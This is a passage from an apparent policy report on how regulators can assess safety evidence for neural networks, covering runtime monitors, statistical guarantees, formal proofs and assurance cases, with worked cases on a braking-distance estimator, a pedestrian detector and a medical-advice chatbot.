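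A numerical confidence score for the whole argument isn't enough to support approval. NASA (2016) examined proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found little evidence that the results would be trustworthy. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate such scores to make an argument look more rigorous than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) calculate them only for arguments that are already logically sound, mainly to assess remaining doubts and to decide how much effort to spend on less critical systems.

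Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases by pointing out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth the cost. This is a fair reply to critics who would abolish safety cases. But a regulator should treat an assurance case as a way of organising and challenging evidence, and give no credit for the document itself. Paying an outside team to write the counter-case seems worth the money.

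### How a runtime monitor moves the burden of proof

Sometimes a developer can avoid proving much about the network. A runtime monitor watches it in use and overrides it when a limit is crossed, so the developer can concentrate on proving that the monitor works. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, stress that a monitor should be simple. Their example is a mobile robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser, with the distance the robot needs to stop:

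stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop. If the monitor always brakes before a stationary obstacle is that close, the robot won't hit it, however badly the network plans the route. The developer has to show that the laser detects obstacles, that the program does the arithmetic correctly and in time, and that the brakes work. The rule needs a larger margin for people walking towards the robot.

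The method needs a simple rule, and often none exists for camera images. A laser can measure the distance to an object but can't tell whether it is a pedestrian, and a car that stopped for every object would be hard to use. No simple rule about pixel values identifies pedestrians either. The monitor then has to be another trained program, so the developer has moved the difficult problem to the monitor instead of solving it. Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor with a statistical guarantee that compares each input with regions where the network was previously right or wrong. They admit that a monitor could also make a network safe by rejecting every input.

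Detecting a failure achieves little unless the system can do something safe after the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues note that complex vehicles usually hand control to a human driver or brake hard. A handover is dangerous when the driver has only a second to react, and an emergency stop may be dangerous on a motorway. An aircraft in flight can't stop.

The third condition is that the monitor catches the failures the network actually makes:

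failures that get through = network's failure rate × share of those failures the monitor misses

Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 inputs and its monitor misses 1% of bad inputs in general. If the two fail independently, an undetected failure occurs once in 100,000 inputs. If both learned from the same data and the monitor misses half of the network's failures, one occurs every 2,000 inputs. A test on the network's own failures can distinguish the two cases, but it needs many failures. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1%, the tester needs about 300 failures, and the monitor must catch all of them. Collecting that many by random sampling would take about 300,000 inputs.

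Shared blind spots weaken the checks that AI systems perform on each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues that tested programs written by 12 AI models for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five gave less than half of the expected gain in reliability. Using a different company's model as a monitor is therefore not enough, and a regulator should ask for evidence that the monitor catches this particular network's mistakes.

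### Case one: a braking-distance estimator

Airbus researchers have studied small networks that estimate how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. Airbus already has a physics model that authorities have validated, but it is too demanding to run on the aircraft's computer, so the network imitates it. The network is safe here if it never predicts a shorter distance than the physics model does.

*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) presents a statistical method. Normally trained networks predicted too short a braking distance more than half the time. The method adds a fixed amount to every prediction, just enough to remove all such errors in 181,000 calibration cases. It then guarantees that at most one prediction in 2,500 is too short, with a one-in-a-billion chance that this bound is false. The guarantee accounts for the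 fixed amount being chosen after seeing those cases. But if a million landings a year resembled the sample, it would still allow 400 predictions that are too short, and it doesn't limit by how much.

A proof can do better here, because engineers know that a faster aircraft needs more runway. If the physics model gives 1,200 metres at 61 metres per second, no speed between 60 and 61 needs more than that. If a sound verifier then proves that the network's output is at least 1,200 throughout that interval, one run of the physics model is enough to cover every speed in it. The developer repeats this for small boxes covering the whole input domain. Training a network to meet such a guarantee can make it less accurate. In one experiment, it raised the network's typical error from 3.3 to 445.7, and a pilot may learn to ignore a system that keeps warning about runways that are long enough.

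Ducoffe also reports an exact check that the network's estimate never falls when an input such as speed rises. The check took less than ten hours on a laptop, but the method works only for networks built from straight-line pieces, such as ReLU networks.

The proofs leave open whether the physics model matches a wet runway or worn brakes. Ducoffe also warns of bugs in existing verifiers and says that nothing assures that a property survives when engineers install the network on the aircraft. An approval should therefore require:

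- a proof over the whole approved range of speeds, weights and runway conditions, in the aircraft's own arithmetic
- a limit on how far the network may over-estimate
- braking trials that check the physics model
- a warning to the pilot when an input leaves the range.

With these conditions, this is about as good a candidate for approval by proof as any network.

### Case two: a camera that detects pedestrians

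A car that brakes for pedestrians is much harder to assess, because nobody can write down which images contain a pedestrian. Researchers have tried to prove that a simpler system stops a car with a camera before it hits a stationary obstacle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how an earlier team replaced the camera with a generative network and checked every starting state in a grid of 10,000 cells, for every image that network could produce. This check covers only generated images, and the emergency-braking problem remained open in September 2026.

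Testing gives more direct evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency-braking system called SMIRK. SMIRK runs in a simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres per hour, with at most one upright pedestrian and no other traffic. Even under such limited conditions, the case needed 34 types of evidence.

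SMIRK has a monitor that rejects images unlike its training data. In tests on objects and pedestrians within 80 metres, the monitor cut false detections from 444 to 13 but raised missed pedestrians from 173 to 193, out of about 101,500. The car doesn't brake when the monitor rejects an image, which Borg and colleagues considered reasonable because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do nothing about sudden braking for no reason. In a driverless car, the same monitor would need a different justification.

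The requirement that SMIRK miss no more than 7% of nearby pedestrians per image also needs care, because successive images show the same person in the same coat, so one miss makes the next more likely. Five misses in a row are therefore more common than the one in about 600,000 expected if misses were independent. A regulator should count encounters with pedestrians instead of images. Showing that the system misses at most one encounter in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss.

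An applicant can offer a statistical guarantee for ordinary encounters on the roads it sampled, plus test results for unusual ones, but no proof that the car detects every pedestrian. Approval is easiest to justify when the system only assists an attentive driver. Regulators should require the car to enforce its own limits on speed, light and weather, and to have a radar check that doesn't depend on the camera. They should also require separate results for children and people partly hidden from view. The developer of a driverless car must also show that the car can stop safely wherever it operates.

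### Case three: a general-purpose model that gives medical advice

A company might ask to sell a chatbot that answers patients' questions without a doctor. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own, because hazards depend on where a system operates. By the same logic, a health regulator should assess a particular medical service, including its users and links to clinics. The company that builds the service has to identify the hazards, since the model's developer can't know every use.

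That company can obtain a statistical guarantee for ordinary questions by having clinicians review random consultations. However, if one consultation in 1,000 involves a heart attack, a sample of 30,000 with no errors contains only about 30 such cases, and the upper bound on the error rate for those patients is 9.5%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the company needs a separate test of about 3,000 heart attack cases, also with no errors. Red-teaming can show how the model behaves when someone misleads it, and a proof can cover a program that stops the model from issuing prescriptions.

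No available method proves that the advice is safe. The model may omit a crucial question, or a long conversation may lead to situations the tests didn't cover. A second model can check the answers but may make the same mistakes. Referring the patient to a clinician is a good fallback if one is available, though a monitor that refers everybody makes the service pointless, and patients can die if the referral is slow.

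On this evidence, a regulator should refuse approval for unrestricted, unsupervised advice. It could approve a narrower service that covers a list of minor conditions, sends anyone with warning signs to emergency care, runs a fixed version of the model and has clinicians review a share of its conversations. The service should also have to pass separate tests for each urgent condition that patients might mistake for a minor one. Many people will ask ordinary chatbots about their health anyway, so the regulator should compare the service with what those patients do now as well as with a good doctor.

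### What an applicant should disclose

Each kind of claim needs its own conditions. The applicant should also always name the exact version of the network, its intended use and the date.

| Claim | What it can support | What to disclose | How a regulator can check it | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A specified property on every input in the domain | Specification, input domain, number format, hardware, verifier and its version, whether it is sound, modelling assumptions | Check a proof certificate, or run a second sound verifier | New weights or arithmetic, a bug that affects the proof, inputs outside the domain |
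| Statistical guarantee | A limit on average failures in ordinary use | Definition of failure, source of the sample, software and settings, number of tests and attempts, confidence, the judge's error rate | Draw fresh cases and judge some of the old ones again | A new version, different inputs, dependent or reused tests |
| Empirical evidence | That a failure or ability exists; weaker support for its absence | Domain searched, method, time, budget, testers' access, state of the safeguards | Repeat reported failures, plant a known fault, hire other testers | A new version, better attacks or tools |
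| Runtime monitor | Control of hazards it detects in time | Trigger rule, delay, fallback, false alarms, share of the network's failures missed | Inject faults and replay recorded failures | A change to the network, sensors or fallback |
| Assurance case | A decision about one stated use | Assumptions, open defeaters, reasons for dismissing others | Commission a counter-case and trace claims to the raw evidence | A false assumption, a serious new defeater, a new use |

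### Independent checks and staged release

Somebody other than the applicant should reproduce the main results. If a result is a proof, the applicant can deposit the weights, specification and software with a laboratory, which can then check the proof's certificate or run a different verifier. The laboratory should also compare a digital fingerprint of the tested files with one from the product on sale.

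Checking the judge takes less work than repeating a large statistical test. If 1% of the answers marked as safe are dangerous, an expert who re-examines 300 of them, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer. The regulator should pick the 300 and, where possible, add some new cases.

Good results can justify a limited release, as in Utah's acne pilot. By the 3/n rule, a company with no failures in 3,000 cases could still have about one in its next 1,000. If reviewers catch nine out of ten failures before they do harm, the next stage could have 10,000 uses with the same expected harm as 1,000 unreviewed uses. Before the release begins, the regulator should set the size of each stage and the conditions for stopping.

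Incident reports can reveal problems that no test covered, but a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. If people report only 5% of failures, 30,000 uses without a report show, at best, that the failure rate is below one in 500. Companies should therefore report total uses, near misses and every monitor intervention. A rising number of interventions can be a warning long before anyone gets hurt. Serious incidents need a short reporting deadline and an investigator who doesn't work for the developer.

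### Changes and expiry

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a change can invalidate an earlier safety argument, although its software was conventional. According to SRI's *Assurance cases*, Boeing originally designed MCAS, which pushes the aircraft's nose down, to act only at an extreme angle and above a certain g-force. Boeing later extended it to less extreme manoeuvres and dropped the g-force condition, so the argument that MCAS would rarely act no longer applied. Bloomfield and Rushby add that nobody had properly dealt with the hazard of a single faulty angle sensor, and two aircraft crashed.

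An approval should therefore list the changes that suspend it, including new weights, hardware or software, and wider use. Rerunning the braking estimator's ten-hour proof after each update is a small burden, but collecting 30,000 new encounters for the pedestrian detector every time would be a large one.

A comparison of the old and new versions can reduce the work. If the old version fails on at most a share p of inputs, and the two versions give different answers on at most a share q, then

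new failure rate ≤ p + q

Measuring q, the rate at which the old and new versions disagree, doesn't require knowing the right answers. If the versions agree on all of 30,000 fresh random inputs, q is at most one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If p, the old version's failure rate, has the same bound, the new version fails on at most two in 10,000 inputs. Confidence in this combined bound is 90%, because either of the two bounds could be wrong. The method suits classifiers but rarely helps with chatbots, because their wording changes from one answer to the next.

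An approval needs an expiry date even if the product doesn't change. A valid proof about fixed weights remains valid, but its assumptions can become false as brakes wear, new kinds of vehicle appear on the streets and doctors revise their guidelines. Red-teaming results go out of date fastest, so a regulator might require new ones every few months and review the assumptions behind a proof every few years.
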